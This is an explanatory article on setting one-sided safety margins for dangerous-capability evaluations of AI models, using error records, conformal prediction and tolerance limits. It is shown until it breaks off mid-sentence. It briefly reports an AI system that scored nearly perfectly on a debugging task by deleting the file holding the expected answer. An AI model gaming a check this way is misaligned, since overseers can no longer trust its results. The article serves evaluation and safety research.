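# Safety margins for dangerous-capability tests when only one direction of error matters

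## What a capability test measures and why its result needs a margin

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and often during training, and some governments run their own. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which set in advance the capability levels (thresholds) at which the developer must add extra safeguards or halt. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of current practice from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them use the tests in much the same way, to establish whether a model has one of the listed capabilities and so inform what the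 company does next.

A capability test estimates what a model can do. The model may be able to do more than it did under test, or less than its score suggests. A margin is an amount that the tester adds to or subtracts from the result before comparing it with the threshold, so that an error of ordinary size does not lead to the wrong decision. To choose a margin sensibly, the tester needs to know what quantity the test was supposed to estimate and how far off similar estimates have been.

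### One evaluation, from threat to safeguards

Designing a capability test starts with describing who might misuse the system and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system onto the market. The official worries about software developers who work at power plants and similar sites, have no security training, and might use the system to attack their employer. Such an insider can already program and knows the site, so help with those things changes little. He lacks the skill to move from machine to machine inside the network while running malicious code, so that is the capability to test. In the example, the threshold is reached when the system's code does this and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold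 while they design the test, so that it is settled before the scores come in.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power plant, so they give it tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. A language model only produces text, so testers run it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write during one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, using a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts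 and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The next step is to compare the result with a threshold. AISI compared Mythos Preview with other models rather than with a danger level, but suppose the threshold were a full takeover in 10% of attempts. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is well above 10%, but with so few attempts the standard 95% binomial interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even a rate just under 10% is therefore hard to rule out.

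Company frameworks usually state their thresholds in words, which makes it harder to compare test scores with them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability, High and Critical. One way for a model to reach High is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". AISI's test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A margin allows for errors in the score, but not for a mismatch between the test and the threat, so someone still has to argue that the score is relevant to the danger.

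A model's capability rating determines which safeguards it needs. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs protections against misuse before release, along with tighter security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.6 Sol High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preliminary results for a later model, Astra, were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

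The rules are also changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported later in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving to each new stage of development, and the company was holding back models such as GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

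### Error, and the effort that defines it

Error here means true capability minus estimated capability, so a positive error is an underestimate. If a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and the test recorded 48%, the error is +12 percentage points.

Whether a model "can really solve" a task depends on the test conditions, including how many tokens it may use. On The Last Ones, models completed more steps the more tokens they had, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. AISI also keeps a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, where it allows only 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that results under this cap understate what models can do. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once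 AISI lifted it.

Tokens are only one ingredient. Elicitation is the general name for the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing time and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). To give "true capability" a definite value, one has to fix an amount of elicitation, and the natural choice for a danger test is the amount that the actor of concern could plausibly apply. Call this the reference effort, *r\**. If *s(r)* is the score that a model reaches with effort *r*, and *ĉ* (read "c-hat") is the estimate from the test, then

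true capability *c* = *s(r\**)

error *e* = *c* − *ĉ*

When testers apply less than *r\**, part of the error is the elicitation gap, which is the additional score they would have obtained with *r\**.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises testers to judge how much elicitation is enough by what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. These adversaries range from groups with the resources to remove a model's safety training to people who copy common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarized in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), likewise calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Companies don't always do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the published frameworks,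 gave one developer 50% on this point because it had listed sensible methods but had not connected them to what a threat actor might do.

A model's true capability is higher when a well-funded team uses it than when a lone amateur does, so a list of past errors is meaningful only if every entry uses the same reference effort. The reference effort also changes after a release, because people outside the company keep finding better prompts and tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving some buffer for this, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

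### Forecasts and measurements

A measurement estimates what a model that testers have in hand can do, while a forecast estimates what an unbuilt or untested model will be able to do, usually by extending a trend. Developers need forecasts because safeguards take time to prepare. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT‑5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, and GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI expected scores to keep rising and began planning as though each new model could reach High.

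A model's score on AISI's cyber tasks is a measurement. In February 2026, AISI estimated from a series of such scores that the length of task the best models complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI cautions that the fitted curve is not a prediction, but anyone who extends it by six months to plan for the next model is making a forecast.

It matters whether a record of errors comes from forecasts or measurements. A forecast can miss because progress sped up or slowed down, which doesn't affect a measurement. People also normally check a forecast against a later test score, because true capability in the sense above is rarely available, so the recorded error leaves out any weakness that the trend and the later test share. For example, if every score behind a forecast used 2.5 million tokens per task, and so did the test that checked it, the forecast could match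 the later score exactly while both were far below what an attacker with 100 million tokens would get.

### Where errors come from

Errors have four main sources.

- **Chance.** A test contains a finite set of tasks, and a different set might have suited the model better or worse (AISI's estimates for long tasks rest on just six of them).
- **Incomplete elicitation.** Testers may apply less than the reference effort, and OpenAI's framework, as ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes it, accordingly treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound.
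- **Faulty scoring.** The scoring program may reward the wrong thing, as in a debugging task that Gekker and colleagues describe, where an AI system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file that held the expected answer and submitting nothing.
- **Growth after the test.** Developers may go on improving the model, as when a newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that had defeated the earlier version.

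These are hard to tell apart in practice. AISI reasonably attributes the stronger results to the newer version, but a rise from three successes in ten to six in ten could be due to chance alone.

### A record of ten errors

Some statistical terms are easiest to explain with numbers, so here is an invented record. A laboratory tested ten models and later established, with the reference effort, what share of the tasks each could really solve. The errors in percentage points, in the order in which it tested the models, were:

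4, −2, 9, 0, −4, 15, 1, 6, −1, 3

Sorted from lowest to highest they are:

−4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15

A quantile is the value that a given share of the errors fall at or below. Eight of the ten errors are 6 or less, so the 80% quantile is 6, and by the same count the 90% quantile is 9. The average error, 3.1, would make a poor margin for a danger test because four of the ten models exceeded their estimates by more than that.

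Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls within a stated bound. Suppose the laboratory had claimed for each model that true capability was at most 9 points above the estimate. It would have been right about nine models and wrong about the one with an error of 15, so the coverage on this record is 90%. The bound is one-sided, limiting only how far true capability can lie above the estimate, so the model with an error of −4 counts as covered even though the test overrated it.

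The laboratory cares about the next model, however, and 90% coverage on old models carries over only under two conditions. The first is that the errors are out-of-sample, meaning they come from models that weren't used to build the method. A curve fitted to ten models will pass close to those ten because it was chosen to fit them. When AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5, which were not part of the fit, both later landed well above the trend.

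The other condition is exchangeability, the assumption that the next model's error is drawn like the past ones, so that their order carries no information. Nothing in the order above looks suspicious. But suppose that the same ten errors had arrived like this:

−2, 0, −4, 1, −1, 3, 4, 9, 6, 15

The quantiles have not changed, and a margin of 9 would still have covered nine of the ten models. But the four largest errors, which average 8.5, are now the four most recent. A random ordering would produce that only once in 210 times, and few people would trust a margin of 9 for the eleventh model. There is some reason to expect real records to drift like this. AISI finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a test with a fixed budget will probably underestimate newer models by more than it did older ones.

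### The decision rule

Let *T* be the threshold and *M* the margin, both on the same scale as the test score. The basic rule is to declare a model below the threshold only if

*ĉ* + *M* ≤ *T*

The rule works because true capability equals the estimate plus the error. If a model passes and its error is no larger than the margin *M*, its true capability is at most *ĉ* + *M*, and therefore at most the threshold *T*. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for developers to use a safety margin of this general kind, and gives under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments as examples of what it should allow for.

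With a threshold of 50% of tasks solved and the 9-point margin from the invented record, a model that scores 40% comes to 49% and passes. A model that scores 44% comes to 53% and does not pass, although its raw score is under the threshold. The laboratory cannot rule out that the second model is dangerous, which is the position OpenAI described with Astra, so it must either test further or apply the safeguards. If the error for that model was only 3 points, its true capability is 47% and the safeguards were unnecessary.

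## Which direction of error does harm, and how its cost sets the margin

Unneeded safeguards delay a product and cost money. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could do far more harm, and the size of the margin should reflect that difference. The harmful direction of error depends on what the tester wants to conclude from the score, so an underestimate isn't always the error to worry about.

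### Below a danger threshold

When a developer concludes that a model is below a danger threshold, only an underestimate can do harm. If the test overestimated the model's capability, the true capability is even further below the threshold and the conclusion still holds.

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model danger tests mathematically, arranging them along a single scale of danger. Their estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest level that any test detected. They assume that a system fails every test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Testing can then fail because the estimate is too low on average, which they call bias, or because testers notice late that a system has crossed the danger threshold.

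Write *r(y)* for the rate at which the tests detect ability at danger level *y*. For a system whose true level is *y_t*, the probability that the estimate comes out at or below *y* is

exp( −∫ *r(u)* d*u* ), with the integral running from *y* to *y_t*

Suppose the rate is 0.2 per point everywhere. The estimate then falls short by 5 points on average, and a system 10 points above the threshold escapes detection with probability exp(−2), about 14%. If the rate is halved, that probability rises to 37%. These rates are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying them for real tests will usually be hard.

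### Good enough to rely on

Now suppose a hospital wants a model to look for security flaws in its software, and plans to cut back its human reviewers if the model finds enough of them. Here an overestimate does the harm, because flaws stay open while the hospital believes that it is protected. If the test underrated the model, the hospital merely keeps paying reviewers whom it could have spared. The tester should therefore subtract the margin, and the hospital should rely on the model only if

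*ĉ* − *M* ≥ *R*

where *R* is the level of performance that the job requires.

The two margins can differ a lot even when they come from the same record. In the invented record of ten errors, 90% coverage against underestimates took a margin of 9 points. The same coverage against overestimates takes a margin of 2, because only one of the ten models fell more than 2 points short of its estimate. A score of 44% therefore counts as 53% when deciding whether the model is dangerous, and as 42% when deciding whether to rely on it.

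Even 42% may be too high, because that record is based on an attacker's reference effort. The hospital's staff will probably put in less effort and run the model with little modification, so this decision should use their effort as the reference.

### No more capable than an accepted model

Sometimes a developer makes no claim about an absolute level and argues instead that a new model is no more capable than one already accepted. Two errors can then do harm, underestimating the new model and overestimating the old one. The true difference is

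*c*(new) − *c*(old) = [*ĉ*(new) − *ĉ*(old)] + [*e*(new) − *e*(old)]

If the new model scores 38% and the old one 42%, the new one looks safer by 4 points. But if the test underestimated the new model by 5 points and overestimated the old one by 3, their true capabilities are 43% and 39%.

The EU's code of practice for AI developers relies on this kind of comparison in two places. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

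Commitment 6 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to protect a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download, probably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. The drafters put no margin in this clause and did not specify which capabilities must be inferior. A model that is weaker at most things but better at breaking into networks would still be worth stealing. Because being inferior to one public model is enough for the exemption, developers also have a reason to compare their model with whichever public model scored highest, and the top score in a group is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

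Appendix 2 is more careful. It allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk. To serve as the reference, a model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have come through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

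- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- On light-weight benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capability, all its scores are at or below those of the reference model.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models that a company might train together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two, little work remains for Sonnet and Haiku. The company need not bring in outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the comparison holds for every risk, it also need not update its report to regulators every six months. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that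 the company need not publish summaries of its frameworks and model reports either.

A mistake in this comparison removes some of the checks that might have caught it. A mistake about the reference model is worse, because several later models may depend on that model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped.

The appendix uses "margin" in two opposite senses. New scores may equal the reference scores "within a negligible margin of error", so a model can pass with a slightly higher score. Developers must also allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which lowers the permitted score. If the reference model scored 40%, a safety margin of 6 points would limit the new model to 34%, so an exact copy of the reference model would fail.

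These provisions are compatible only if the two models' errors mostly cancel. If both errors have standard deviation *s* (a measure of their usual spread) and correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the difference is

*s* √(2(1 − *ρ*))

This is 1.41*s* if the errors are unrelated, so a comparison needs a wider margin than a single measurement. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.63*s*, and a much narrower margin is enough. Running both models on the same tasks with the same tools helps raise the correlation, but the average errors may still differ. For example, a fixed token budget that holds newer models back more than older ones would make the new model look too weak. The code's glossary also specifies that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a result for one version may not hold for another with better tools.

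METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written templates for developers' own rules. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) repeats the exemption for models inferior to a public one, again without a margin. In another template, for developers well behind the leading companies, METR proposes that their models score "substantially lower" than the leading models of early 2024. This includes a margin but doesn't give a number for it. The reference point is also fixed, whereas under Commitment 6 it rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

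### Two meanings of "conservative"

Researchers often describe an estimate as conservative without naming the decision it is for. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well AI agents would score on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, in January 2026. Their low forecast, 55%, came from models running in a simple scaffold. Their high forecast, 66%, also drew on the best results from public leaderboards. They call the low forecast conservative and warn that their method might be "too conservative" because it ignores recent gains from letting models compute for longer.

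In science, a conservative forecast is usually the low one, because a careful researcher avoids claiming more progress than the evidence supports. In safety engineering, a conservative figure errs on the side of safety, so for a danger threshold it is the high one. Suppose the threshold on Cybench were 60%. An official who planned around the low forecast would have expected models to stay below it and prepared no safeguards, while the high forecast would have given him reason to prepare them.

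For the hospital, 55% would be the cautious figure. When a new model is compared with an accepted one, the cautious approach is to use a high estimate of the new model's capability and a low estimate of the accepted model's. "Upper bound" and "lower bound" are clearer terms than "conservative".

### From costs to a quantile

Once the harmful direction is known, the costs of the two errors determine the margin. Take the danger decision, and let each point by which the error exceeds the margin cost *a*. This is uncovered underestimate. Let each point by which the margin exceeds the error cost *b*. This is excess margin, which leads to safeguards on models that didn't need them. The expected cost of a margin *M* is

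*C(M)* = *a* · E[max(*e* − *M*, 0)] + *b* · E[max(*M* − *e*, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the errors that might occur.

To find the cheapest margin, consider raising *M* by a tiny amount. Let *F(M)* be the probability that the error is at or below *M*. With probability 1 − *F(M)* the error is larger than the margin, and the increase saves *a* per point. With probability *F(M)* it isn't, and the increase wastes *b* per point. Raising the margin therefore pays as long as *a*(1 − *F(M)*) is greater than *b* · *F(M)*, and it stops paying when

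*F(M)* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The best margin is therefore the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the error. If a point of uncovered underestimate costs 19 times as much as a point of excess margin, this is 19/20, the 95% quantile. At 99 to 1 it is 99/100, the 99% quantile. Only with equal costs would the median be right. (Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller decides how many newspapers to stock.)

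The invented record shows how much the choice matters. With costs of 19 and 1, the average cost per model comes to:

| Margin (points) | Uncovered underestimate | Excess margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (the average error) | 41.0 | 2.2 | 43.2 |
| 9 | 11.4 | 6.5 | 17.9 |
| 15 | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The margin with the lowest loss is 15, the largest error in the record. It would still be 15 at a ratio of 99 to 1, because ten errors are too few to distinguish a 95% quantile from a 99% one.

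For a smooth error distribution, the two ratios do give different margins, and the size of the difference depends on the distribution's shape. If errors are normally distributed with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, the 95% quantile is 13.2 points and the 99% quantile is 16.6. The constant detection rate of 0.2 in Bova and colleagues' model implies errors with the same average and spread but a long tail of large underestimates, which puts the quantiles at 15.0 and 23.0. A developer who is unsure whether the true ratio is 19 or 99 can tolerate that doubt if errors are normal, because the margin changes by only 3.4 points, but with the long tail it changes by 8.

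The harm from an error may not grow point by point. Missing a dangerous model may do its harm all at once, and a model far below the threshold does no harm even if the test underrated it by 20 points. Suppose wrongly clearing a dangerous model causes a fixed loss *H*, wrongly restricting a safe one causes a fixed loss *K*, and *p* is the probability, given the score, that true capability is above the threshold. Clearing the model has an expected loss of *pH* and restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*K*, so the developer should clear it only if *p* is at most *K*/(*H* + *K*), which is 5% when *H* is 19 times *K*. If the size of the error doesn't depend on the score, this is the same rule as before, with the *H*/(*H* + *K*) quantile as the margin. If harm grows faster than capability, the margin should be wider.

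### The pinball loss

Statisticians use the point-by-point cost in quantile regression, a method for predicting a chosen quantile instead of an average. For a quantile *τ* and a miss *u* = *e* − *M*, the pinball loss is

*τ* · *u* if *u* is zero or positive, and (1 − *τ*) · |*u*| if *u* is negative

When *τ* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the pinball loss multiplied by *a* + *b* is *a* per uncovered point and *b* per excess point, which are the costs in the derivation above. Multiplying by a constant doesn't move the minimum, so the margin with the lowest pinball loss also has the lowest expected cost. For a 95% margin, the pinball loss is 0.95 per uncovered point and 0.05 per excess point.

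Pinball loss lets a tester vary the margin with, for example, the token budget or how many months ahead a forecast is made, instead of using one number for every model. The tester chooses the formula with the lowest total pinball loss on past cases. Ordinary regression minimizes squared misses, which penalizes both directions equally and so estimates the average error.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

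A standard 95% interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If errors are normally distributed, the ends are 1.96 standard deviations from the center. A danger decision needs protection only at the upper end, so the full 5% can go there, and the one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard deviations above the average error. If errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin is 8.2 points instead of 9.8. With a threshold of 50%, a model can then pass with a score as high as 41.8% instead of 40.2%.

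A developer who uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval as its bound gets 97.5% coverage. This treats each percentage point by which the bound is too low as 39 times as harmful as each point by which it is too high. The developer may want that ratio, but it should choose it knowingly. In small samples, the bound is also noticeably higher than a one-sided 95% bound. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the simulated corporate network, which gives an upper bound on its success rate of about 65% with the two-sided interval and about 61% with the one-sided bound.

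### What an unnecessary alarm costs

All of this depends on *b*, which some people would set close to zero. Under the EU code, a developer that can't show a model's risks are acceptable has to take measures before it proceeds, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards, and repeating the risk assessment. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a repeat could easily add a month.

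The safeguards can be substantial. For a model that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, METR suggests security that would stop most attackers from stealing the model, with independent confirmation that it works. Before release, METR suggests adding identity checks for customers who want advanced chemistry and biology, monitoring of use, filters on inputs and outputs, and thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. The developer also could not publish the model's parameters.

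The argument for treating these costs as negligible is that a developer can lift a restriction after further tests, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack. The code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. Much of the spending also isn't wasted if capabilities keep rising, because the developer will need the same safeguards for a later model. Companies have sometimes accepted the expense. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all added safeguards because their models *might* have reached the biological danger level.

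Taken literally, though, a cost of zero makes *a*/(*a* + *b*) equal to 1, and the margin has to cover the largest possible error. Hardly any model would pass, and the developer might as well restrict every model without testing it. The code's recitals also call for measures in proportion to the risk, and for reducing biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". An alarm can also reduce safety. Withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from the people who would fix them, and evaluators who spend a month on a harmless model have less time for a dangerous one.

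The argument that false alarms do negligible harm is convincing when an alarm only leads to more testing, but much weaker when it halts development. A developer can therefore use more than one margin. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the threshold is 50%. If missing a dangerous capability is 99 times as bad as running unnecessary tests, the margin is 11.6 points, and any score above 38.4% triggers more tests. If missing it is only 4 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, the margin is 4.2 points, and development stops at scores above 45.8%.

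## Turning a record of past errors into a one-sided margin

How bad one direction of error is relative to the other determines which quantile of the error a developer should use as its margin. The developer has to estimate that quantile for the distribution of all errors, including future ones, from a short list of past errors. Statisticians have several methods for this, with different assumptions and guarantees.

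To compare them, suppose that the laboratory with the invented record of ten errors tests ten more models and later finds these errors, in percentage points:

7, 1, −3, 5, 12, 2, −1, 8, 3, −5

Sorted together with the first ten, the record is now

−5, −4, −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15

The twenty errors have an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 5.3. Every method below assumes that the next model's error comes from the same distribution as these twenty, which may well be false for AI models.

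### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The name comes from splitting past cases into one group for building the estimator and another for measuring its errors, so that the errors are out-of-sample. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the recipe. The tester gives each past case a score that is higher the worse the estimate was, sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one with rank

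*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *α* is the acceptable chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. The method works with any score, and the choice of score makes the bound one-sided or two-sided. A danger test should use the signed error itself, which puts overestimates at the bottom of the list, where they can't widen the margin. The size of the error without its sign would give a two-sided bound.

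For 90% coverage, 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, so the laboratory takes the 19th error, which gives a margin of 12 points. For 95% coverage, 21 × 0.95 is 19.95, so it takes the 20th, which gives a margin of 15 points. With a threshold of 50%, a model can score up to 38% and still pass at 90% coverage, or up to 35% at 95% coverage.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the coverage guarantee "almost obvious", and the proof is short:

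1. Put the next model's error together with the *n* past ones, which makes *n* + 1 numbers. Assume for now that no two are equal.
2. If the errors are exchangeable, every ordering of these numbers is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1.
3. The new error is no larger than the *k*-th smallest past error exactly when its own rank is *k* or lower. The probability of this is *k*/(*n* + 1).
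4. Because *k* was rounded up, *k*/(*n* + 1) is at least 1 − *α*.

Ties can only raise the coverage. In the example, the 12-point margin covers the next error with probability 19/21, or 90.5%, and the 15-point margin with probability 20/21, or 95.2%.

The proof also shows that the margin of 9 points, which covered nine of the laboratory's first ten models, had only a 9/11 (82%) probability of covering the eleventh. For at least 90% coverage from ten errors, the laboratory needed a margin equal to the largest error, 15 points.

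Even the largest of *n* past errors covers the next one with a probability of only *n*/(*n* + 1). A 90% margin therefore takes at least 9 past errors, a 95% margin takes 19 and a 99% margin takes 99. If the record is shorter, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors. The convention is then to make the margin infinite, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) does, so no model could pass a danger test however low its score. A developer that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard would need a 99% margin, but it has probably checked far fewer than 99 models with the full reference effort.

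The guarantee also holds only on average across all kinds of model. Vovk describes a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. Similarly, a margin could cover every small model and miss one large model in ten. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that computing a separate quantile for each group guarantees coverage within each group, but each group then needs 19 past errors of its own for a 95% margin.

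### Wilks' tolerance limits

The 95% in a conformal guarantee applies across many repetitions of the whole exercise, each time collecting a new record, computing a margin from it and testing one more model. A real laboratory collects only one record, and if that record happens to contain no large errors, the margin will be too small every time the laboratory uses it.

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, works out how much a margin's true coverage varies from one record of past errors to another. If the error distribution is continuous and the margin is set at the *k*-th smallest of *n* past errors, the share of future errors it covers follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. A margin set at the largest of twenty past errors therefore covers 95.2% of future errors on average, but about one record in eight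 gives a margin that covers less than 90%.

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks proposed limits that deal with this directly. A tolerance limit covers at least a share *p* of future errors with a stated confidence, where the confidence is the proportion of records that would produce a good enough limit. For the largest of *n* errors the calculation is simple. Let *q* be the true *p* quantile, so that each error has a probability *p* of being at or below *q*. If the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* are at or below *q* is *p*ⁿ. Otherwise at least one error is above *q*, and a margin equal to the largest error covers at least a share *p*. The confidence is therefore

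1 − *p*ⁿ

To have 95% confidence of covering 95% of future errors (engineers write this as 95/95), *n* must be at least 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. Shorter records give much less:

| Past errors | Chance that the largest covers the next error | Confidence that it covers 90% of future errors | Confidence that it covers 95% of future errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 65% | 40% |
| 17 | 94.4% | 83% | 58% |
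| 20 | 95.2% | 88% | 64% |
| 38 | 97.4% | 98% | 86% |
| 59 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 95% |

A tester needs 299 past errors to claim 99% coverage with 95% confidence, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019). *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) explains that a tester with a fixed record can instead use the formula to calculate how much coverage that record supports. With twenty errors, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that a 15-point margin covers at least 86% of future errors.

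No method can get a 95/95 limit from twenty errors without assuming something about their distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that only limits taken from the sorted sample can be free of such assumptions, and the highest value in this sample gives only 64% confidence of covering 95% of errors. *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (2026), a paper on two-sided intervals, similarly leaves the smallest samples out of its simulations because no assumption-free guarantee is possible for them at 95% confidence.

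Assuming that errors are independent can overstate how much evidence a record contains. Five versions of one model, tested by the same team with the same scaffold, may all have much the same error, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single entry.

Wilks' method is popular in nuclear engineering, where analysts simulate a reactor accident many times with slightly different inputs to estimate a high percentile of an output such as peak temperature. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured how far the method overestimates that percentile. When the outputs were normally distributed, the largest of 59 runs was on average about 41% above the true 95th percentile. Analysts can reduce the excess by making more runs and using a value below the largest. The second largest of 93 runs also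 gives 95/95, as does the fourth largest of 153. Hallee and Metzroth recommend 153 runs, which reduced the excess to 21%.

Unlike a nuclear engineer, who can order another hundred runs, an AI developer can't order another hundred models to lengthen its record of errors. The margin must also be set at a whole-number rank in that record, a limitation that *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out, and this makes a short record harder to use. For example, a laboratory with 80 errors has more than it needs to set the margin at the largest error with 95% confidence, but too few to set it at the second largest. It must therefore use the largest and accept 98% confidence when it wanted 95%.

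Some nuclear statisticians object to the 95/95 rule itself. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) reports a simulation of 1,000 samples of 59 values each, in which the maximum of one sample was as likely as not to be higher than that of the sample before it. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* calls the chance of getting a higher limit on a repeat "a remarkable weakness". The complaint is odd, because two samples drawn in the same way must each have an even chance of containing the higher maximum. The rule is meant to put about 950 of the 1,000 maxima above the true 95th percentile, and it does. The practical danger is that a developer might choose among records. If it collected two records of 59 errors and used the lower maximum, it would have 91% confidence instead of 95%.

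### Normal tolerance factors

A laboratory with twenty errors can get more confidence by assuming a shape for the distribution. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* (2005), an international standard, provides a distribution-free method and one for normally distributed data. In the normal case the margin is

*M* = *ē* + *k* · *s*

where *ē* is the average of the past errors, *s* is their standard deviation and *k* is now a tolerance factor taken from a table. The handbook *Statistical Intervals* has a chapter of such tables. For 95/95 the factor is 2.91 with ten errors and 2.40 with twenty. It rises steeply in very short records, and the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives 4.20 for five errors and 7.66 for three.

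The laboratory's first ten errors averaged 3.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, so it would have needed a margin of 19.7 points based on those alone. With all twenty errors, it needs a margin of 3.0 + 2.40 × 5.33, or 15.8 points.

If the laboratory knew the true average and standard deviation, the usual one-sided factor of 1.645 would be enough. It has only estimates, and either may be too low. One record of ten in twenty has a standard deviation less than 61% of the true one. With a factor of 1.645, the margin would reach the true 95% quantile slightly less than half the time. The tabulated *k* is the value for which

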